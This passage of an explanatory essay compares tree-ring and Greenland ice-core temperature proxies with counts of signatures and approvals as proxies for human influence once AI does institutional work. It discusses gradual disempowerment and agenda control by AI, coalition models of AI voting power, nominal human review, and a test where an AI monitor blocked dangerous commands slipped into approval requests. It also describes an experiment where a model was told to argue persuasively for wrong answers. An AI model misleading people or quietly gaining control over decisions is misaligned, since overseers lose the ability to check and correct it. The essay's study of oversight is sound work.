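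Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries*, written for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group sceptical of mainstream climate policy, that the inquiries were rushed, had unclear terms of reference and took too little care over the independence of their panels. Russell's team worked for the university whose staff it was investigating, so its judgement of their honesty deserves some caution. Its finding about the graph depends much less on trust, because anyone can compare the cover and its caption with the tree-ring series that Briffa's team had published.

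## A second case from Greenland ice

Researchers can't be sure whether tree rings missed warmth in earlier centuries, but they resolved a similar doubt about another climate proxy. For decades they had estimated past temperatures in Greenland from the oxygen in old snow. In the 1990s they measured the temperature deep inside the ice sheet and found that Greenland had cooled about twice as much in the last glacial period as the oxygen estimates had suggested.

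### How snow records temperature

A small share of the oxygen atoms in water are oxygen-18, which is heavier than ordinary oxygen-16. Water containing oxygen-18 condenses more readily, so as moist air cools on its way from warm seas to Greenland, rain and snow remove a disproportionate amount of it. Boyle (1997), in *Cool tropical temperatures shift the global δ18O-T relationship*, describes this as a progressive distillation. The colder the air becomes, the less oxygen-18 remains to fall as snow.

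Researchers express the result as a departure from seawater, in parts per thousand (‰):

δ18O = (R_sample / R_seawater − 1) × 1,000

R is the ratio of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16. Snow in central Greenland today has a δ18O of about −35‰, which means that its ratio is 3.5% lower than that of seawater. To convert such values into temperatures, researchers assume a straight line:

δ18O = a·T + b

The slope a is the change in δ18O for each degree. To calibrate across space, researchers measure temperature and δ18O at many sites today and fit a line through them. To calibrate across time, they compare changes in temperature and δ18O at a single site. Reconstructing past climate requires the slope across time, but polar thermometer records are short and rarely come from the same place as an ice core. Most researchers therefore used the slope across space. They again relied on the uniformity assumption,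 in this case that when a site cools by ten degrees, the δ18O of its snow changes by as much as it differs today between that site and one ten degrees colder.

Across Greenland today, the slope of δ18O against temperature is 0.67‰ per °C, a figure cited in Werner, Mikolajewicz and colleagues (2000), *Borehole versus isotope temperatures on Greenland*. In ice from the coldest part of the last glacial period, δ18O is 6 to 8‰ lower than in today's snow. Dividing the midpoint, 7‰, by this slope gives a cooling of about 10 °C, which is also the isotope estimate in Krinner and Werner (2003), *Impact of precipitation seasonality changes on isotopic signals in polar ice cores*.

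### Heat left over from the glacial period

An ice sheet three kilometres thick takes many thousands of years to adjust to a change in climate. Snow that fell in the glacial period carried its cold down with it, and more than a kilometre below the surface the ice in central Greenland is still colder than it would be if the climate had never changed. Borehole thermometry uses this leftover cold to estimate past temperatures. In its simplest form, the calculation rests on the equation for heat in sinking ice:

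∂T/∂t = κ·∂²T/∂z² − w·∂T/∂z

T is the temperature at depth z and time t, κ measures how readily heat spreads through ice, and w is the speed at which the ice sinks. The first term on the right describes how temperature differences between neighbouring layers even out, and the second describes how old snow carries its temperature downwards as it sinks. Full models add the heat that rises from the rock below and the heat that the ice generates as it deforms. Researchers assume a history of surface temperatures, calculate the present temperature at every depth, and adjust the history until the calculated temperatures match those measured in the borehole.

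Cuffey, Alley and colleagues (1994), in *Calibration of the δ18O isotopic paleothermometer for central Greenland, using borehole temperatures*, applied the method to a hole 217 metres deep, where the temperatures mostly reflect the last few centuries. The best slope was 0.53‰ per degree, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.69. Earlier estimates, mostly from comparisons between places, ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, so the calibration across space seemed roughly right. Cuffey and colleagues recommended their slope for at least the last five or six centuries and did not extend it to the glacial period.

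That was wise, because measurements from a much deeper hole at the same site led to a different result a year later. Cuffey, Clow and colleagues (1995), in *Large arctic temperature change at the Wisconsin-Holocene glacial transition*, found a warming of about 15 °C from average glacial conditions to the Holocene, the warm period of roughly the last 11,600 years. The coldest parts of the glacial period were probably 21 °C colder than today. The average warming was at least three times as large as in the tropics and mid-latitudes, so the correction also changed how unevenly the planet was thought to have warmed.

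Johnsen, Dahl-Jensen and colleagues (1995), in *Greenland palaeotemperatures derived from GRIP bore hole temperature*, found a similar result in a second deep hole, at the summit of the ice sheet. After correcting for changes in the height of the ice, they put the warming at 22 °C, measured from the late glacial period, when it was colder than the glacial average. Cuffey and Clow (1997), in *Temperature, accumulation, and ice sheet elevation in central Greenland*, give 20 °C for a comparable interval at the first site.

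Cuffey and Clow let the slope differ between four periods. Inverting their conversion formulas to give ‰ per degree shows how far each period's slope was from the slope across Greenland today.

| Comparison | Slope (‰ per °C) |
|---|---|
| Between places in Greenland today | 0.67 |
| Over time, last 500 years | 0.46 |
| Over time, 500 to 3,000 years ago | 0.25 |
| Over time, 3,000 to 8,000 years ago | 0.25 |
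| Over time, more than 8,000 years ago | 0.33 |

With a slope of 0.33‰ per °C, a fall of 7‰ means a cooling of about 21 °C instead of 10 °C. The slope over the last 500 years is much closer to the modern one, which explains why a test on recent centuries had been reassuring. As with tree rings, the calibration's success over a short period with little climate change was poor evidence that it would hold for larger and slower changes.

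For these estimates, Cuffey and Clow did use the isotope record for the shape of the temperature history, meaning when it was relatively warm or cold, but they used the borehole to determine the size of the changes in degrees. If every change in δ18O had been twice as large, the fit would have doubled the slope and given the same temperatures. Errors in the isotope record could therefore have affected the timing, but hardly the overall amount of cooling. Werner and colleagues also cite borehole estimates independent of the isotopes, which put the coldest part of the glacial period 23 ± 2 °C below the present.

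A borehole gives only a blurred temperature history because heat spreads, so it can't show how cold one particular century was. According to Cuffey and Clow, it resolves averages over centuries in the late Holocene, but only averages over a few tens of thousands of years for temperatures 40,000 years ago.

### A check from trapped air

Air trapped in the ice allowed a test of a much shorter period. The upper 80 metres or so of the ice sheet is porous snow, and air moves through it until the snow packs down enough to seal the air in bubbles. The air in a bubble is therefore younger than the ice around it. Cold snow packs down more slowly, so a larger age difference points to a colder climate, provided the snowfall is known.

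To measure this difference, researchers must find the same event in both the ice and the air. Severinghaus, Sowers and colleagues (1998), in *Timing of abrupt climate change at the end of the Younger Dryas*, used the sudden warming that ended a cold spell about 11,600 years ago. When the surface warmed, the snow deeper down stayed cold for several hundred years. Heavier gas molecules drift towards the cold end of a temperature gradient, so the air at the bottom of the porous layer gained nitrogen-15, and the bubbles that formed there preserved the excess. The warming also appears in the ice as a jump in δ18O.

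Severinghaus and colleagues counted 809 yearly layers between the two marks, give or take 20. The difference at the site today is about 195 years. Lower snowfall, which also slows the sealing of bubbles, accounted for part of the larger past difference. They entered the age difference and the snowfall into a model of how snow compacts and obtained a temperature of −46 °C for the cold spell. For present conditions, the same model gave −30 °C, one degree from the measured value.

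| Method | Temperature in the cold spell (°C) | Difference from today's −31 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, calibrated across space | −39 | 8 |
| Oxygen, calibrated with the borehole | −47 | 16 |
| Age difference between air and ice | −46 ± 3 | 15 |

The new estimate was within a degree of the borehole-based one. It differed from the other by seven degrees, more than twice its stated error. It used the jump in δ18O to locate the warming in the ice but did not use the size of the jump, so a wrong slope could not have affected it.

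The check has weaknesses too. The snowfall figure came from Cuffey and Clow's model of the ice sheet, so the two methods shared an input. The compaction model was itself calibrated across space, using 17 sites in Greenland and Antarctica. But temperatures at those sites ranged from −15 to −57 °C, which covers the temperatures in question, and compaction does not depend on where the moisture came from or how much oxygen-18 it contained. If the compaction model were wrong, its result would have agreed with the borehole result only by coincidence.

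### Why the calibration failed

Snow records the temperature only at the time the snow falls. Suppose the winter half of the year averages −41 °C and the summer half −21 °C, with equal snowfall in each. The year's snow then reflects the true annual average of −31 °C. If both halves cool by 20 degrees, to −61 and −41 °C, and snow stops falling in winter, the year's snow reflects only the summer average of −41 °C. The apparent cooling is then 10 degrees instead of 20.

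Werner and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated the glacial climate in a model that tracks oxygen isotopes. In the model's glacial winters, colder and drier air reached Greenland from further north, and less than a millimetre of precipitation (measured as water) fell each month. The slope between places in the modern simulation was 0.58‰ per degree, but the slope between the glacial and modern climates was only 0.23‰. Weighting each month's temperature by its snowfall raised the glacial-to-modern slope to 0.41‰ and lowered the modern one to 0.53‰. The seasonal timing of snowfall therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two slopes in the model.

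The simulation overstated the problem, since its δ18O was only 3.7‰ lower in the glacial period than in the present, roughly half the difference in real ice. Earlier isotope models found no notable shift in the season of snowfall, but they did not clearly reproduce the disagreement with the boreholes either. A comparison of 13 climate models provides better support, since eight of them showed a similar shift. *GCM analysis of local influences on ice core delta signals* also attributes much of the 10 °C gap to the season of snowfall, but finds a weak bias in the opposite direction in central East Antarctica. A correction that works in Greenland could therefore make Antarctic estimates worse.

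The source of the moisture matters because δ18O reflects how much the air has cooled since it left the sea, rather than how cold it is on arrival. Air that left a cooler sea lost less of its heavy water on the way, so its snow looks as if it fell in a warmer place. Boyle proposed that tropical seas 5 °C cooler than today's could explain most of the disagreement. Glacial seawater also contained more oxygen-18, which adds a small shift. With both effects, a local cooling of 14 °C would lower δ18O by about 5‰ instead of 10‰, giving an apparent slope of 0.37. Boyle conceded that the close match with the borehole slope might be misleading because the calculation was so simple.

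Werner and colleagues tested this idea by cooling the tropical seas in their model. The effect was in the direction Boyle had predicted, but it was small compared with that of the missing winter snow. They also labelled water vapour by its place of origin to see whether Greenland's snow had come from different regions in the glacial period. The North Atlantic supplied 28% of the snow in the modern simulation and 26% in the glacial one. Some other regions' shares changed more, but they found no major change in the overall mix.

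Part of the gap may also arise because the borehole records temperature at the surface of the ice, while δ18O reflects temperature in the clouds where the snow formed. Air just above an ice sheet is often colder than the air higher up, especially in winter. Cuffey and Clow roughly estimated that this difference could have been 6 °C larger in the coldest part of the glacial period, and thought even that was probably too high. The air above Greenland may therefore have cooled somewhat less than the ice surface, although Werner and colleagues found that this affected the slope much less than the season of snowfall did.

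### Why this case was easier to settle

The relation between places in Greenland was sound and still is, but researchers mistakenly used it for changes over time at one place. Tree-ring researchers had calibrated over time from the start, and the relation in the northern network held for about eighty years before it failed, so distinguishing carefully between space and time would not have warned them. Both cases do involve a mismatch between the season a proxy records and the season a researcher wants, which also accounted for part of the divergence in the Rocky Mountains.

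The ice sheet had kept a physical trace of past temperatures. Heat moves through ice by well-understood rules, so researchers could estimate glacial temperatures without knowing how snow acquires its oxygen isotopes. Wood keeps no comparable record of past summer warmth. The error in Greenland was also about 10 °C, far larger than the uncertainty of the borehole method. The gaps in the large tree-ring reconstructions are only a few tenths of a degree, so a measurement that imprecise would reveal little about them.

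Researchers could also correct the Greenland estimates before they agreed on the cause, by replacing the old slope with one from the borehole. In their review, *Validity of the temperature reconstruction from water isotopes in ice cores*, Jouzel, Alley and colleagues (1997) could not yet rank the possible causes, but they still judged it reasonable to use isotopes as a thermometer once calibrated. The cause matters much more for tree rings, because pollution would leave medieval estimates intact and a heat limit might not.

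Boyle pointed out that if shifts in snowfall season or moisture source were to blame, the isotope thermometer would be unreliable wherever a borehole could not calibrate it. In central Greenland, boreholes can calibrate it only for about the last 40,000 years, because uncertainty about the heat rising from the rock largely hides any earlier climate signal. The previous warm period, about 127,000 years ago, is well beyond that limit. Earlier estimates put Greenland as much as 8 ± 4 °C warmer then, according to Sime (2025). Sime, Sivankutty and colleagues (2025) report in *More modest peak temperatures during the Last Interglacial* that simulations with several isotope models suggest a smaller peak. Borehole temperatures cannot confirm this result.

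## What counts of staff and signatures stand in for

In Greenland, researchers could check the oxygen record against heat left in the ice. There is no such check for how much control people have over an institution, and observers usually rely on counts of staff, signatures, approvals and hours of review (involvement indicators). These counts were a fair guide while people did the work. Once AI does the work, they can stay level while human influence falls.

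### Why institutions respond to people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. People have explicit means of control over these systems, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit ones, because the systems can't function without human work. A government needs clerks to handle claims, soldiers to follow orders and workers to pay taxes, and any of them can strike, resign or refuse. A government that ignores their interests for long will have trouble governing, even without elections.

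If AI replaces this work, the government depends less on the people who do it. Their strikes and refusals then disrupt the government less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment because a series of small improvements in AI could bring it about, without a sudden AI takeover.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out how technology becomes embedded in society. This is a fair criticism of the forecast because laws, unions and habits can slow or redirect the use of AI. It gives less reason to trust the counts, because a society that resists by requiring a human signature on every decision will have many signatures even if the signers have little influence. Influence could also pass to the few people who own or direct the AI, and a total for all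 humans would not show that shift.

Staff numbers have therefore been a proxy for both the judgement that staff put into decisions and the trouble they could cause by leaving. An office that keeps its staff after software has taken over their work has as many people as before, but loses most of that judgement and leverage.

### Influence and presence

Human influence depends on whether a different judgement would have changed the outcome, so people can take part in a decision without having any influence on it. Suppose an officer approves all 100 of a program's recommendations in a week. If the officer read every file and would have refused any recommendation that seemed wrong, all 100 outcomes depended on the officer's judgement. The record would show the same 100 signatures and no refusals if the officer would have clicked "approve" whatever the file contained, even though none of the outcomes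 would then have depended on the officer's judgement.

Political scientists have long defined power in a similar way. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, quote Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. They also warn against reducing power to resources, such as money, or to a single number, and measuring influence by counting staff does both.

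People need to be able to change an outcome and to know what their choices will do. David Krueger, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, gives an extreme example in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. An AI hands someone a remote control to the universe but doesn't explain the buttons. Every press changes the world, but the person can't use it to get anything they want. An official choosing between two options whose effects only the software can predict has the same problem on a smaller scale.

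*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that deciding which influence matters is partly a value judgement. It also warns that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared. An applicant may care whether anyone read the file, while a minister may care only whether the office followed the policy. A single software system could preserve the minister's influence while removing the caseworker's.

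### When judgement was the limiting factor

Signatures once tracked human influence for much the same reason that tree rings at the treeline tracked warmth. Human judgement was scarce, and every decision required some.

Imagine a benefits office with 20 caseworkers who each spend six hours a day on claims. Reading a claim, weighing it and writing the decision takes three hours, and signing takes about a minute. The office can issue about 40 decisions a day, and each signature is evidence that somebody has spent three hours thinking about a claim. Now suppose software writes the decisions and the caseworkers only sign them, at a minute each.

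| | Caseworkers | Hours worked per day | Decisions signed per day | Human time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers write the decisions | 20 | 120 | 40 | 3 hours |
| Software writes the decisions | 20 | 120 | up to 7,200 | 1 minute |

Staff numbers and hours stay the same, and signatures can rise 180-fold. Only the time per decision shows a change, and it is a weak sign, because a minute may be enough for a simple claim and an officer can leave a file open while doing something else.

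Ministers have always signed letters that they did not write and barely read, so a signature was a poor proxy for the signer's own views or influence. It was still a good proxy for human influence in general, because an official had used their judgement in writing the letter. When software writes the letter, the signature can fail as a proxy for anyone's influence.

### Decisions settled before the signature

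People can also judge carefully and still have little influence, if software has already made most of the decision. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, a program passes ten of them to a manager, and the manager spends a day choosing one. Whatever the manager decides, the other 490 applicants can't get the job. Picking one person out of 500 takes about nine yes-or-no choices, each halving the field. The program has made between five and six of them, leaving the manager with about three. This arithmetic treats all the applicants as equally plausible, so it overstates the program's share if most were plainly unqualified. If the manager wrote the screening rules, some of the program's choices were the manager's.

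Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, call this agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes it as the subtlest way to lose control, because people never learn of the options an AI has left out. Political theorists had the idea decades earlier. Kim and colleagues cite work from 1962 on a second "face" of power, the ability to limit what others get to decide about.

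Software can also affect how people judge the options they do see. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence. A caseworker who reads an AI summary instead of the file may think hard about it and never learn of a medical letter the summary left out, yet the record would show a signature and a reasonable review time.

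### A large influence with a tiny headcount

Counting people can also understate their influence. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. It contains 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng gave only occasional mathematical instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Measured by headcount or lines written, human influence on the proof was close to zero.

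But Peng had set out to test the AI on this theorem and, with collaborators at Columbia University, had designed Prove2Me, the platform the agents used to coordinate. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the work succeeded only after a switch to Prove2Me. With a different goal or platform, the agents probably would not have produced the proof in those 11 days. Peng had far less influence over the thousands of steps in between, so how much influence one person has depends on which part of the outcome is considered.

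In a later run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Comparing the two runs can't isolate the effect of Peng's steering, because the second team was also larger, used a newer model, and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved results from the first attempt. The later run does show that people can settle a good deal before the work begins, and a count of those present during the work would miss them.

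Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check proofs in a way it can't check a benefits office's decisions. Here, one program checked every step and another confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem, so one person could delegate nearly everything without losing control of the goal.

### Proposals for measuring influence

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) makes the most formal proposal, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can together determine the outcome, and it is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

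A small committee shows what this adds to a headcount. Three officials decide by majority, so any two of them form a minimal coalition. If the other two vote at random, each official's vote changes the result half the time. Now give two AI systems a vote each. A majority is three out of five, and there are ten minimal coalitions:

| Members of the minimal coalition | Number of such coalitions |
|---|---|
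| Three officials | 1 |
| Two officials and one AI | 6 |
| One official and two AIs | 3 |

The committee still has three officials, but they can win without an AI's vote only if they all agree. Each official's vote now changes the result three-eighths of the time. If the two AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, that share falls to a quarter, and the pair wins unless all three officials oppose it.

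Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. The other routes are human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part, and agenda control. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A committee of humans that requires unanimity would also fit that description, so the number of humans in the coalition matters as much as the number of coalitions.

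Applying the model to a real institution is harder. An analyst who works out the coalitions from the rule book will measure only formal authority. If two of the three officials always follow the AI's advice, the table above stays the same, even though the AI effectively controls four of the five votes. To find the real coalitions, the analyst would have to know how each person would have voted without the advice, and that means already knowing the influence the model was supposed to measure.

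Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. These trends are easy to collect, but a low override rate, like the officer's 100 approvals, could mean either that the recommendations are good or that nobody is checking them.

Krueger makes a broader version of this objection. Many proposed measures track how much people use AI, but heavy use may either empower or disempower them. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be building things they couldn't build before. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, also distinguishes disempowerment from deference. Krueger suggests adding user interviews to the adoption figures and sending reviewers cases they should reject.

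The objection applies to *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard that gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and government. Such figures can show where AI is taking over work, and so where signatures deserve less trust, but not whether the people there have lost influence.

### When the count becomes a target

Trees don't know that anyone is measuring them. Institutions do, and they can raise a count without raising human influence.

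Goodhart's law, named after an observation that Charles Goodhart made in 1975, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, all of which could affect involvement indicators:

- **Regressional:** proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated, so the office with the most approvals is probably not the one with the most human influence.
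- **Extremal:** the relation held only within the usual range. Forty signatures a day meant careful reading, but 7,200 do not.
- **Causal:** changing the proxy does not change the goal. A rule that demands a second signature adds a signature, and perhaps no second judgement.
- **Adversarial:** somebody games the measure on purpose.

Gaming can make a measure misleading as well as noisy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which M is the measured score, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. When the discrepancies are normally distributed, the problem stays mild. When very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of G, the highest scores go with lower values of the goal. A regulator who ranked benefits offices by approvals per caseworker might see this, because an office that approved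 claims without reading them would rank highest.

British data protection law gives organisations a reason to show that a person was involved. Its rules on automated decisions apply only to significant decisions taken with no meaningful human involvement, according to draft guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In its impact assessment for that guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO observes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making. It also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight, though practice varied widely. Many of those checks may be thorough, but the percentages don't measure thoroughness.

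The word "meaningful" is meant to make the law depend on a person's influence over a decision rather than their presence. According to legal guidance published by Chambers, a directory of law firms, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. That rules out a signature added afterwards, but not a reviewer who has the authority and never uses it.

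Some of the gaming consists only of words. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. But a count can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. A manager who must cut a backlog and keep a human signature on every decision will tend to end up with one-minute reviews.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as military operations and critical infrastructure. A minimum would stop an institution from removing people altogether and keep some expertise available if people later wanted to take back control of decisions. But it would also make the number of people a target, and so a worse measure of their influence.

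### How far the comparison with tree rings holds

Both proxies can fail in the same way, when the factor that limits them becomes plentiful. Larches in the warm southern taiga diverged more than those in the far north, which suggests that signatures will lose their meaning first where AI already drafts competent decisions. Short-term checks may not reveal the failure, because a busy month will still produce more signatures than a quiet one. Similarly, rings in the northern network still differed between warm and cool summers after their trend had drifted.

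Tree rings failed to show a rise in temperature. Signatures would err in the opposite direction by failing to show a fall in influence, so an institution that trusted them would believe its people were still in control and would have little reason to investigate.

The comparison with tree rings is weakest on calibration. Researchers discovered the divergence by comparing tree rings with thermometer records, which also showed its size in degrees and roughly when it began. Nobody has a long record of human influence to compare with the past century's staff numbers, so nobody has calibrated these counts. People assumed that the counts tracked influence because it was plausible, and any estimate of how far that relation has since broken down would rest on that assumption.

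A failing proxy is easier to investigate in an institution than in a forest for two reasons. First, the cause is often easier to find. An office can look up whether a person or a program wrote a draft, whereas researchers still disagree about the roles of dimming and drought in tree-ring divergence. Second, an office can run experiments on current decisions, such as giving a reviewer a claim with a deliberate error to see whether the decision changes, while researchers can't change the summer of 1450 to see whether the ring changes.

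## Evidence that human review can become nominal

Review is nominal when people keep approving decisions but their judgement hardly affects the outcomes. Detecting this requires evidence beyond the number of approvals, such as how long people spent reviewing or what they did when a recommendation was wrong.

### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 Poland began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jędrzej Niklas, describes how it worked in job centres across almost 350 towns and cities. The program used 24 facts about each person, taken from registration and an interview. It put about two-thirds of people in the second category, which received the most help. It put around 30% in the third, for people with problems such as chronic illness, disability or addiction, and in practice job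 centres offered them little.

Clerks had the final say on every result, since they had to accept or refuse each category the program proposed. According to early statistics, they changed the category in just under 1 in 100 cases.

Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These responses make it unlikely that clerks agreed with the profiling on the merits 99% of the time.

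The override rate may still understate how much the clerks influenced the results. When they asked someone about the main obstacle to finding work, they had to match the reply to one of 22 preset answers. A clerk could have steered the result by picking a different answer, and the statistics would have shown agreement with the program. Practice also varied: in many areas the computer's result was effectively final, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment.

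The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court found that it breached the constitution.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

How often people override a system depends on the system as well as on the people. Let e be the share of its recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and f the share of correct recommendations that they override by mistake. Then

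override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

The table shows three imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 cases and override ten.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate program, careful clerks | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker program, hurried clerks | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poor program, clerks who override at random | 200 | 2 | 8 | 198 |

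An inspector who knew only the override rate could not tell these offices apart, even though the clerks' judgement corrects every error in the first office and is useless in the last.

A falling override rate is also ambiguous. Suppose clerks always catch half of a program's errors and never override a correct recommendation. If the program's error rate drops from 10% to 2%, overrides fall from 5% to 1% even though the clerks are just as careful.

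### Insurance denials signed in batches

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent so little time on each case that their review was almost certainly nominal. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica examined internal records with The Capitol Forum and found that, over two months in 2022, the doctors used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

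Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the doctor's signature is supposed to show that the review took place. Cigna has a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepts for each diagnosis, and software flags claims that don't match it. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

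Denying 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. An ordinary denial usually goes through a nurse and then a doctor, and can cost a few hundred dollars to process.

Cigna's own planning also suggests that the doctors' judgement made little difference. In 2014, when the company was paying every claim for a certain nerve test, officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They could forecast the denials before a doctor had seen any of the claims because the list would decide them.

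Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It declined to answer further questions. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna health plans have since sued the company in California over the system.

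Cigna's reply gives some reason to think the denials were right, since a claim with the wrong code may deserve refusal however briefly a doctor looks at it. It gives much less reason to think the doctors influenced the decisions. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these cases.

PXDX is more than a decade old and works from a list of rules, so it is not AI in the current sense.

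### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. By default, many have asked the user to approve each risky step, which can mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of such requests in Claude Code, the company's own agent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate is weak evidence of how closely users read them. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything out of habit.

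A test with a command known to be dangerous is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second AI system checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having a person check after auto mode would have added very little.

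Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. Developers might also read more carefully when a command could delete their own files than the testers did in a test environment. But real users would have to be several times more alert than the testers for an approval to be good evidence that somebody had checked the command.

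By June 2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this type. These users are at least partly missing from the approval figures, so the 97% covers only the requests that users still chose to see.

### Who reviews AI-written code

Software projects have a later check, because someone normally has to accept a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the shared code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%.

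Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing AI-written and human-written changes about equally often, but what they did in those reviews differed. This comparison does not support the conclusion that people neglect AI-written code, which these figures seem to show.

| Within the same projects | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
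| Reviewed changes that only people reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that give an AI agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Human comments that discuss the change or the workflow | 65.5% | 93.6% |

A count of pull requests with human participation would therefore miss a large difference in how people participate. It is less clear which kind of participation has more influence. Telling an agent to fix a fault changes the code, whereas the last row of the table includes remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me", which may change nothing. Duma and colleagues also caution that someone may read a change closely and accept it without commenting. They did not measure whether the reviews found any errors.

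Other studies of pull requests disagree about how much attention people give to AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when contributors used AI to change code they had no previous ownership of, about 80% of the changes were merged without explicit review. Among changes written without AI, contributors with no previous ownership got the most feedback. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. Both findings could be true if many AI-written changes get no review and the rest get more than usual.

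Rejections are as hard to interpret as approvals. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Peralta and others, which found that only 35.7% of rejected AI pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A project that rejects many AI pull requests may have careful reviewers, or it may have changed its plans.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Laboratory experiments avoid some of this ambiguity because the researchers know which advice is wrong. They mostly study automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

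In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a language model that keeps misleading them. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, and could change their own answers. In the first four of these conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers.

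Across the four experiments, people who received feedback accepted a consistently accurate model's advice 67% of the time and a consistently wrong model's advice 21% of the time. People who received no feedback did not know which kind of model was advising them, and they accepted the wrong model's advice 48% of the time and the accurate model's 38% of the time.

Feedback also had a drawback when the model had been reliable. In the first experiment, the model persuaded 96% of the students for whom it argued for a false answer right after giving four correct ones. There were only 24 such students, and the researchers had chosen the question each student was least sure about, so the figure is probably near the upper limit. It still illustrates a problem for anyone who supervises a good system, since seeing a long run of correct recommendations does little to prepare them to spot a wrong one.

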